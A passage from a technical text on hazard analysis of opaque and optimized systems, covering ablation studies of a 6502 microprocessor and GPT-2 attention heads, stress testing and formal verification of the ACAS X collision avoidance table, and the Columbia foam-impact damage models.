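Thompson proposed including such changes in the search. The program would score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that did well on all of them could not depend heavily on any one chip. He acknowledged that the search could not cover every combination of conditions, so a circuit could still fail under an untested combination.

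Designs optimized in a simulator, like the wireless circuits described earlier, cannot come to depend on effects the simulator leaves out, but those effects can still disturb the finished chip.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, instead studied a chip that engineers already understood at every level, from transistors to logic gates to the adders and registers that the gates form. The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers. An earlier team had photographed it, mapped its 3,510 main transistors, and written a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to this simulator to see whether those methods would recover what engineers already knew.

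In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then tried to start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as failed if the simulated processor did not draw the first frame.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
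| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, but this does not affect the conclusions. About 5% of the transistors stop only one game when disabled, so an analyst could call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as addition, and no part of the chip is specific to a game.

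Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a particular kind of addition before its first frame. A fault in the circuit for that addition would stop only Donkey Kong. If a fourth game used the same addition, the fault would stop it too, but an analyst relying on the label "Donkey Kong transistor" would expect that game to be safe.

The results are more useful for hazard analysis than this criticism suggests. They amount to the effects column of an FMEA, with an entry for every transistor that is correct for the fault and games Jonas and Kording tested. If the processor only ever had to start these three games, an analyst could use the table without understanding components such as adders.

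Some of the 1,565 transistors that showed no effect may matter only later in a game, or only for instructions that none of the three games uses while starting. A transistor can also fail by staying off, which an FMEA would list as a separate fault. The experiment tested one kind of fault over a short part of three programs, so it left most of the processor's possible conditions untested.

Jonas and Kording say they would have learned much more from the experiment if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor was running. With a short test program for each instruction, an analyst could record which transistors each instruction needs. The analyst could then predict how a fault would affect a new game from the instructions the game uses. But this requires knowing that the processor executes instructions, and reviewers of an opaque design may not know what the equivalent units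 are.

### Patterns in the processor's activity

Jonas and Kording also recorded the processor's activity without disturbing it. They found five transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five was directly involved in setting that brightness. The dependence probably came from differences between stages of the game. An analyst could have wrongly concluded from this correlation that the transistors controlled brightness.

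Most pairs of the 64 transistors showed little or no correlation, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. The parity failure described earlier is an extreme case of this.

They then divided the chip into regions and averaged the activity in each. A test called Granger causality checks whether past activity in one region improves predictions of activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. For Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. For Donkey Kong, it wrongly linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

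The analyses did find some real structure. One method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which closely matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A method that grouped transistors by their connections found clusters with different roles, such as storing a value. None of these results explained how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording knew which signals to compare the results with only because engineers had already named them.

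### Parts that back each other up

Removing one part at a time can also miss important parts, much as a first-order index can miss an input that acts only in combination. If either of two pumps can cool a reactor, stopping one has no effect on cooling. The microprocessor experiment removed transistors only one at a time, so it could not detect backups among the 1,565 that seemed unnecessary. Testing all of their about 1.2 million pairs on a single game would take more than two years, assuming one minute per run.

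*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied backup components, which take over when others are removed, in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, and has to produce "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three attention heads, components that move information between words, as the main source of the correct name. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight other heads took over. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

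Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Suppose cooling pump A is running, pump B starts only if A stops, and lamp C has nothing to do with cooling. While A is running, removing B or C does not affect the cooling. After the reviewer stops A, removing B stops the cooling, but removing C still has no effect.

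Their method measures the effect of removing each candidate part *u* twice, once with the main set of parts *S* in place and once without it. The difference contains every interaction between the candidate and the removed set:

effect of *u* without *S* = effect of *u* alone + Σ *I*(*u*, *R*)

where *R* runs over every non-empty group of parts in *S*, and *I*(*u*, *R*) is the interaction between the candidate and all the parts in that group. For the pumps, the effect of B alone is 0 and its interaction with A is 1. With three main heads there are seven such groups, and a single extra removal per candidate captures their total without measuring each one.

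The researchers ranked 141 candidate heads by how much each head's effect grew after the removal. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, which is worse than chance. The method therefore depends on knowing which heads to remove. Trying every set of three among the model's 144 heads would require about 487,000 tests.

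Backups may also become more common as training continues. In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), the smallest group of heads that must be removed together to destroy a copying ability grows from one or two in small models or early in training to three in large models or late in training. The paper recommends examining a mechanism soon after it first appears. A similar approach worked for Thompson and Layzell, who could see the response to pulse length more easily in the tone detector's ancestor. If an optimizer saves its intermediate designs, reviewers can examine earlier versions too.

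### When a second fault repairs the first

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) show that removing more of a neural network can do less damage. They evolved a small network that plays Space Invaders with an average score of 337, compared with 148 for random play. When they cut its connections one at a time, cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. But removing neuron 0 entirely, along with that connection and ten others, did no harm.

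Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 raises its activity, and neuron 0's connection to itself lowers it. Cutting only the self-connection makes "no action" the winning output too often, so the player stands still. If the connection from neuron −4 is also cut, nothing raises neuron 0's activity any more and the score recovers.

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single removals with Shapley values, treating the network's parts as the players and its game score as the gain. They estimated each part's average contribution from 1,000 random orders of removal. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, though removing it alone had almost no effect. The connection from neuron −4 received a large negative value because it lowers the score whenever the self-connection is missing. The values did not explain the mechanism, so they had to measure interactions between pairs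 of connections and then watch the neurons' activity during a game.

The fault tree methods described earlier assume that adding a fault never makes a failed system work again. This network violates that assumption, because disconnecting neuron −4 lets it play again after the self-connection is cut. Reviewers relying on the assumption would record the cut self-connection as a minimal cut set and skip every combination that contains it. They would overestimate the failure probability, which is usually the safer mistake, but they would also miss a way to keep the network playing.

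### Replies to the microprocessor study

Gaël Varoquaux, a machine learning specialist, objected in The Economist's *Through a glass, darkly* that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be, since it processes information one step at a time. He added that neuroscience has made real progress, for instance on how the visual system handles lines and shapes. Jonas accepted both points. The first objection is weaker for opaque designs in general, because they include chips as well as neural networks. If a method fails on a simple chip with perfect data, we would need other evidence before trusting it on a stranger one.

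Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor at once, and the result was still hard to interpret. This weighs against the view that Rafael Yuste, who develops tools for recording brain activity, gave in The Atlantic's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*. He thinks that having to study single neurons has held neuroscientists back, and that recording whole circuits will show how groups of neurons work. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, replied that moving from neurons to circuits repeats the mistake of expecting data about the parts to explain the whole.

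In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues cite the microprocessor result in support of studying behavior carefully before looking for its causes in the brain. They argue that knowing how to change a system is different from understanding it, partly because different circuits can produce the same behavior. For a hazard analyst, knowing how to change the system is often enough. Thompson and Layzell chose their experiments according to what they needed to know about the tone detector's long-term behavior, whereas Jonas and Kording deliberately applied standard methods without a hypothesis about the processor.

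Tyler Benster offers a more constructive reply in NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*. Benster suggests directly controlling the inputs of small parts of the processor, which Jonas and Kording did not try. A researcher would first vary the voltages on a single transistor and learn that it acts as a switch, then test small groups of transistors and recognize logic gates, then groups of gates that form adders, and so on up to the whole chip.

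This would probably work on the 6502, because its designers built it from modules that do the same job wherever they are. Benster doubts that anyone knows what the brain's equivalent modules are. The tone detector adds another difficulty, because its cells affect one another without wires between them. Thompson and Layzell knew every cell's logic function and how the cells were connected, but when they put the same functions together on separate chips, the circuit did not work.

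## An aircraft collision avoidance system designed by optimization

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a device that warns pilots of nearby traffic. When two aircraft are within about 20 to 40 seconds of a possible collision, it also issues an instruction, called an advisory, to climb, descend or hold altitude. For decades this device has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules that engineers wrote. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up each advisory in a table of numbers that an optimizer computed.

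The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had several teams search for failures while ACAS X was still a prototype. They looked for near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### How the optimizer makes the table

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos helped develop the method at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and describe it in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). Engineers supply a model of how the aircraft and pilots are likely to behave from one second to the next, and a penalty for each undesirable event. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a very large penalty and an advisory a small one. Reversing an advisory or requiring a steeper climb adds a further penalty.

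The optimizer divides all possible encounters into discrete states, each with its own altitudes, speeds and so on. For each state *s* and advisory *a*, it calculates the expected cost of everything that follows:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the chance that the next state will be *s*′, and taking the minimum means assuming that the system will give the best advisory *a*′ in that state. The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of the possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backward one second at a time. It doesn't have to list the possible flight paths, which outnumber the particles in the universe. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table.

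Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 for an NMAC and 10 for an advisory. If the chance of an NMAC is 0.5% with no advisory and 0.1% with a climb advisory, the expected penalties are 50 and 20, so the table gives the climb advisory. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.02%, the expected penalties are 10 and 12, so the table gives no advisory, although a climb would make an NMAC five times less likely. The designers accept some risk because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often.

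### Why reading the table does not reveal its hazards

ACAS X is less opaque than the evolved tone detector, because engineers chose the costs and the model and can plot parts of the table. One plot surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, because it showed that when two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the best action can be to delay the alert. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that waiting shows which aircraft will end up higher, so the system is less likely to send a pilot the wrong way.

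Most of the table cannot be inspected this way. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues counted 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values in a version called run 13. Each score also averages over all the futures the model allows, so a reader cannot tell which futures produced it or distinguish a risk the designers accepted on purpose from a mistake.

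Aircraft in flight are nearly always between grid points, so the system interpolates the scores. Suppose that at one grid point "climb" scores 10, "level off" 7 and "descend" 0, and that at the next point the scores for "climb" and "descend" are swapped. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" both score 5 and "level off" has the highest score, 7, although it is not the best advisory at either point. Other calculations then adjust the result, for instance when the ground is close.

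### Estimating the risk from simulated encounters

Analysts estimate the collision risk by simulating large numbers of encounters and counting the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). They draw the encounters from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they come near each other. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) list models based on 1,683 to 427,367 encounters recorded by radar.

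*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports FAA results for TCAS and a late prototype of ACAS X on three sets of encounters.

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000, TCAS | NMACs per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS X was safer on all three sets, and on another set it also cut the number of alerts by about half. The improvement in safety ranges from 17% to 54%. Chance cannot explain the difference, because almost 1,900 NMACs occurred with ACAS X even in the smallest set, if all its encounters count equally. The sets evidently contain different mixtures of encounters, and SA01 must consist mostly of very difficult ones. How much safer ACAS X is in service therefore depends on which mixture is closest to real traffic.

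### Searching for the most likely path to an NMAC

Random simulation is a slow way to find out how NMACs happen, since in the LLCEM set ACAS X has only one in about 5,700 encounters. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the most likely path to a failure directly. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, controls the random events in the simulator. If *x*<sub>t</sub> stands for the random events at second *t* and *s*<sub>t</sub> for the state of the encounter, the program tries to maximize

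*p*(*x*<sub>0</sub>|*s*<sub>0</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>|*s*<sub>1</sub>) × …

among paths that end in an NMAC. The reward has three parts:

- log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub>|*s*<sub>t</sub>) at each step, which is lower for less likely events
- a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in an NMAC
- −*d* if it ends without one, where *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing path gets the highest score. The bonus has to be large enough for any failing path to score higher than any safe one. The program uses the distance *d* to identify which safe encounters came closest to failing. Like subset simulation, the search could therefore miss a failure that it can reach only by going through encounters with large separations.

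The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state that the team could neither read nor set. The team instead searched over the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. It builds a tree of seed sequences and favors branches with high rewards, adding a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Reviewers could do the same with any opaque design whose simulator lets them set the seeds.

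Lee and colleagues ran the search on 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found an NMAC in 18 of them. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. The team chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a conflict, and the program then picked the worst maneuvers it could find, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk. For the other 82 encounters, nobody knows whether an NMAC was impossible or the search missed it.

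Few of the NMACs had a single cause. In one, both aircraft turned toward each other and passed through the same altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversal came too late.

With three aircraft, the search found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters, some of them caused by how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages about which one will go above the other. If A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A, every aircraft receives conflicting instructions. Normally only one aircraft has such a conflict, and it stays level while the others go around it. In these encounters all three received the same advisory, so they gained no vertical separation. No number of two-aircraft tests could have revealed this problem, which the developers already knew about and which also affects TCAS.

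### Failures that only one of the systems has

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. They ran two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one for each system, so that the aircraft behaved identically until the advisories differed. The reward went up if ACAS X failed and down if TCAS did.

The search began from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in an NMAC for ACAS X alone. With the roles swapped, 39 paths ended in an NMAC for TCAS alone. Paths from the same start tend to be similar, so a fairer comparison is the number of starts that produced such paths, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If the systems were equally easy to break, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. The simulations of millions of encounters are much stronger evidence that ACAS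 X is safer.

The search was more useful for showing what the designers had given up. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both pilots early enough, but ACAS X did not.

### Sorting the failures into readable categories

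The team had to sort these NMACs by hand. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that does the sorting. The data come from 10,000 simulated encounters in stress tests of an earlier prototype, and 863 of these encounters ended in an NMAC. Each encounter has 77 quantities recorded every second for 50 seconds, or 3,850 values.

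An ordinary decision tree splits cases with rules such as "vertical speed at second 21 is below 10", which fail if the same event happens a few seconds earlier. The new program uses rules about the whole encounter, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". A grammar defines which rules are allowed, and an evolutionary search looks for the one that best separates NMACs from safe encounters, with a penalty for length. The program then splits each group again, up to four times. The rules that lead to each final group form its description, which the program can translate into English.

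One of the trees had 16 groups, six of which were categories of NMAC. In category 6, the two aircraft receive their first advisories at different times and cross in altitude before the first pilot has responded. The pilots' responses then bring the aircraft closer together, and the corrected advisory comes too late. The team found the same pattern by hand in the two-aircraft tests.

A HAZOP team could use this category directly, because it includes a deviation (crossing in altitude during the response delay) and a consequence, and it suggests a change, such as issuing the first advisories to both aircraft at the same time. The tree resembles the fault trees learned from data, with the categories under an OR gate and the rules for each category under an AND gate. As with those trees, a rule can describe an effect of the failure rather than a cause. For example, a sharp change in vertical speed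 just before an NMAC could be a pilot's attempt to escape.

The best version of the program classified 95.9% of new encounters correctly, but always predicting "no NMAC" would have been correct for 91.4%. The published averages for precision and recall imply that the trees identified about 84% of the NMACs, and that about 28% of the encounters they labeled as NMACs were safe. The missed NMACs, roughly one in six, fell outside every failure category. They may be the most important to examine by hand in a hazard analysis, since they could include a kind of failure that the trees have not separated.

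### Comparing the table with proven safe regions

Jeannin and colleagues analyzed the table without an encounter model. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it cannot have an NMAC, and called these the safe region. They then checked whether the table gives each advisory only inside its safe region.

The calculation uses ordinary mechanics. If an aircraft has a vertical speed *v* and the pilot accelerates upward at *a* until reaching the advised speed *w*, its change in altitude after *t* seconds is

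½*at*² + *vt* until it reaches *w*, and *wt* − (*w* − *v*)²/2*a* after that.

For a level aircraft told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, *w* is 25 feet per second. The expected acceleration is a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft is at least 461 feet higher after 20 seconds, well clear of an intruder at its old altitude. The pilot may climb faster, so the safe region has to allow for every stronger response. The researchers used a program that checks mathematical proofs to prove that no response the model permits leads to an NMAC.

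They compared these regions with all 648 billion grid points of run 13. With an assumed three-second delay before the pilot responds, about 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was outside its safe region but another available advisory was inside its own. The remaining 97.7% include points at which no available advisory was inside its safe region, so not all of them were safe.

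Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, give an example in which the advisory itself causes the NMAC. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, and the aircraft are closing at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The first aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second and the intruder is descending at 25. If both continue, the first aircraft passes 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the first aircraft gains only another 68 feet while the intruder descends 500, which leaves them 32 feet apart. In an earlier paper, the researchers attributed a similar case to the table's inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft meet. The developers set out to improve that estimate.

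Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X would have corrected the advisory a few seconds later. In the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore also identified the states from which a second advisory could still prevent an NMAC. Excluding those states left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly and strongly they assumed pilots would react. In one, the table's advisory was to keep descending below an intruder that was descending faster. Even the steepest descent available could not have avoided the intruder, but a climb would have.

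These numbers are not probabilities of failure, because the designers placed the grid points to make the table accurate, with more at close range, and some points may never occur in flight. The team turned many of the counterexamples into test encounters and ran them on the complete system to find out which ones mattered.

### What each method could find

Jeannin and colleagues could find unsafe advisories no matter how unlikely the situation was, and they could account for infinitely many pilot responses at each point. A search guided by likelihood might never reach most of those points. The safe regions do not depend on the table, so analysts can reuse them for the next version. They can also build the regions into the system to block any advisory not proven safe when a proven one is available, which would make the system safer without anyone having to understand the table.

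The proofs, however, cover only two aircraft, one with the system and one without it. They assume that both fly in straight lines when seen from above, that the intruder's vertical speed is constant, and that all measurements are exact. They could not have revealed the conflict among three aircraft or the NMACs that involved turns. The comparison also left out interpolated scores and the later adjustments. Stress testing ran the whole program, including its tracking of the other aircraft and its coordination messages, but could not show that any encounter was safe.

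The ACAS X developers had independently found the "do not climb" flaw by simulation, which makes it a useful check on both approaches. Simulation can therefore find a flaw of this kind, but this one case does not show how many others it misses. To estimate that, somebody would have to take a random sample of serious counterexamples and count how many the simulations had already found.

### How far the results depend on the encounter model

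Both the estimated risk and the choice of the "most likely" failure depend on the encounter model. If an NMAC requires three independent maneuvers, and each is twice as common in reality as in the model, the true risk is eight times the estimate. The estimate can also be too high. Lee and colleagues think sudden vertical maneuvers are rarer in reality than in their simulator, which leaves out the early traffic warnings that make pilots more careful.

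The pilots in the stress tests always obeyed advisories, exactly five seconds after a first one and three seconds after a later one. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. The search could not have produced this accident because it could not make a pilot disobey. The sensors also had no noise. Pilot response and sensor noise, like the temperature of Thompson's chip, never varied enough in the tests to show their effect.

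The optimizer has the same weakness, because it can account only for situations in its model. In 2012 the model did not include approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly close together. Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the table on a separate set of these approaches and found that ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third, although it issued far fewer overall. Testing only on encounters from the optimizer's model would not have revealed the problem.

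Reviewers of other optimized designs can take the same precaution by having a different team build the test model from different data. They can also estimate the risk with several plausible models and report the range, as the three FAA encounter sets allow.

### The present standard and later work

RTCA, a US standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the case for certification. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1 MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2019) corrected problems that manufacturers had found while building the first units. Xa is the version for large aircraft, and Xo adds modes for situations such as parallel approaches. EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023) made further changes after more experience with the system.

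The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) added ACAS X to its international standards in 2022. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* cites simulations that predict fewer NMACs with ACAS X than with TCAS. A European Union regulation (2025) allows turbine aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or carry more than 19 passengers to use ACAS Xa in place of the current TCAS.

It is less clear how many aircraft use ACAS Xa. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that it is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft, but according to undated FAA slides, no manufacturer had applied for certification under the original US equipment standard. Service records will eventually provide a test that does not depend on any encounter model, but NMACs are so rare that this could take many years.

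Other researchers have extended both kinds of analysis. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) restates the search method in a general form and includes ACAS X as one case. Engineers have also applied the method to autonomous cars. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game between the two aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the safe regions to show how a proof about one version of a model can carry over to another. The paper restates the original theorem, which rules out a collision only if the encounter starts inside a safe region.

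ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal instructions and needs a very large table, so researchers proposed replacing the table with a much smaller neural network fitted to it. Most later studies checked only the network's output for given inputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the network together with the motion of the aircraft over a whole encounter and found that the network could allow a collision.

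## Two models used beyond the conditions they were fitted to

The risk estimates for ACAS X could be wrong if real encounters differ from the radar records behind them. The same problem affects any fitted model when engineers extrapolate beyond its data. In 2003, engineers applied a formula fitted to tests with small debris to a much larger piece that had hit the space shuttle Columbia. Extensive checks of the F/A-18 fighter's control system failed to reveal an out-of-control motion that later destroyed several aircraft. Engineers designed both vehicles by hand, so neither is an opaque design, but they relied on fitted models for behavior they could not easily calculate.

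### The Crater formula

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers estimated the damage while Columbia was still in orbit.

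They used a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply a piece of debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. It began in 1966 as an equation for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft. Engineers adapted it to the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985 and compared it with tests that used small pieces of foam, ice and metal. The predicted depth is

*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)<sup>0.45</sup> *d* ρ<sub>P</sub><sup>0.27</sup> (*V* − *V*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2/3</sup> / (*S*<sub>T</sub><sup>1/4</sup> ρ<sub>T</sub><sup>1/6</sup>)

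Here *L*, *d* and ρ<sub>P</sub> are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface, and *V*<sub>0</sub> is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. *S*<sub>T</sub> and ρ<sub>T</sub> are the strength and density of the tile, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant.

The formula predicts a crater depth for debris of any size, and the depth doubles if the debris's length and diameter both double. At the same speed, it predicts that a foam cylinder as large as the one in the Columbia analysis would make a crater about 11 times as deep as the largest cylinder in the tests would. Nobody had checked whether real craters grow this way.

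### Foam 400 times larger than the test pieces

| Quantity | Tested or validated range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 247 m/s | About 213 m/s |
| Density | 16 to 48 kg/m³ | 38 kg/m³ |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Diameter | 1 to 5 cm | 15 cm |
| Volume | Up to 0.05 liters | 20 liters |

The speed, density and proportions were within limits, but the diameter was three times the upper limit, and the volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. The tests had also used single tiles instead of groups of tiles as installed on the shuttle.

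A piece could meet every limit on the formula's inputs and still be far from the data. A foam rod 5 centimeters thick and a meter long would meet the limits on diameter and proportions, but its volume would be about 40 times that of the largest test piece. Listing a separate range for each input therefore makes the tested region look larger than it is.

According to the Board, engineers had not tested larger debris because they did not believe any could hit the shuttle. But large pieces had been coming off the same part of the tank since 1983. One that came off three months before Columbia's launch was about 4 liters in volume, 80 times the size of the largest test piece. Comparing the flight records with the range of sizes tested would have revealed the gap before anyone needed the formula in an emergency.

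### Two predictions of serious damage

For the tiles, Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the depth of the craters in the tests with small pieces, and because it did not account for the dense, much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had probably not penetrated the tiles.

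The front edge of the wing consists of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material. To assess these panels, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders about 2 centimeters thick and 10 centimeters long. It predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would break through a panel. A study of possible paths for the foam included one that hit the front edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that foam would not break through at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this step, but the team did not analyze the panels further.

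Foam is about 24 times less dense than ice, but Columbia's foam was so large that it weighed about 20 times as much as one of the ice cylinders. Its size matters more for panels than for tiles because the two break in different ways. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an appendix by James Walker of Southwest Research Institute, explains that a tile starts to crush when the pressure on its surface exceeds its strength. That pressure depends on the foam's speed at right angles to the tile and hardly at all on the foam's size. A panel can break because of the total load on it, which is the pressure multiplied by the area of contact, so a larger piece of foam can break a panel even if it exerts less pressure than ice.

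The analysts could have resolved much of the uncertainty with pictures of the wing. Engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of Columbia in orbit, but senior managers declined to get them. The Board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

### What the impact tests found

After the accident, investigators fired foam at real wing panels with a gas gun. In June 2003, according to Graham Warwick in Flight International, a 0.76-kilogram piece hit panel 6 at 234 m/s and an angle of 20 degrees, leaving a crack about 7.5 centimeters long. In July, a piece of the same mass hit panel 8 at 237 m/s and 25 degrees and broke a hole about 40 centimeters across.

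The foam's speed at right angles to the surface was only about 25% higher in the July test, but the damage was far worse. This could be because a panel fails abruptly above a certain load, or because panel 8 was weaker or was hit in a worse place. Two shots at two different panels are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and Warwick reports that the panels vary widely in impact resistance.

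The tiles were damaged much less. Investigators fired foam five times at a tiled landing gear door, at angles of 5 to 13 degrees. Two shots did no damage and three made small gouges that started at the edges of tiles. These results agree with Walker's model, in which a tile starts to crush only when the foam's speed at right angles to it exceeds 68 m/s. At Columbia's impact speed, the foam has to hit at an angle of about 17 to 19 degrees for this to happen.

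The engineers were therefore probably right to discount the tile prediction, but they were wrong to discount the one for the front edge. The small-scale tests gave them no way to tell the two cases apart. Crater had overestimated damage from pieces of up to 0.05 liters, but that was no reason to expect an overestimate at 20 liters, even though the tile prediction turned out to be one.

Walker's model also extends beyond small pieces, but there is a physical reason for extending it. Walker crushed samples of foam and tile to measure their properties, then calculated the pressure at impact from the conservation of mass and momentum. The calculation explains why the size of the foam does not affect the speed at which damage begins. The model can also be used for conditions outside the tests. For example, if the tile were 20% weaker, the calculated critical speed would fall from 68 to 39 m/s.

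The model also showed that the foam's spin, which Crater leaves out, could affect the damage. Video of the launch suggested that the foam was spinning, and the first estimate was 30 turns a second. At that rate, one end would move at about 45 m/s relative to the center, enough to turn a harmless 8-degree strike into a damaging one. Investigators later lowered the estimate to 18 turns a second, at which the same calculation puts the strike just below the critical speed.

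### Estimating a linear model around one flight condition

The F/A-18 case involves motion over time. System identification of a state machine, as in the TLS study, works with a short list of messages and states, whereas an aircraft's speeds and angles vary continuously. Engineers usually begin with a steady flight condition, called a trim point, and describe small departures from it with a linear model:

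d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

The list *x* contains departures from the trim values of the angle of attack (how far the nose points above the direction of travel), the sideslip (how far it points to one side), the roll, pitch and yaw rates, and the bank angle. The list *u* contains the movements of the control surfaces, and the tables *A* and *B* contain the coefficients. In one model of the F/A-18, the coefficient linking sideslip to roll is about −7, so one degree of sideslip changes the roll rate by about 7 degrees per second every second.

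To estimate the coefficients from a flight, engineers move the control surfaces, record the motion, and choose the values that minimize the squared difference between the measured and predicted accelerations. Each acceleration needs nine coefficients, one for each of the six quantities in *x* and one for each of the three control surfaces.

The control movements have to vary independently. Suppose the true roll acceleration is 4.2 times the aileron angle plus 0.6 times the rudder angle, but the pilot always moves the rudder half as far as the aileron. The recorded acceleration is then always 4.5 times the aileron angle. Coefficients of 4.5 and 0 would fit the record as well as the true ones, but would give wrong predictions if the pilot moved the rudder alone.

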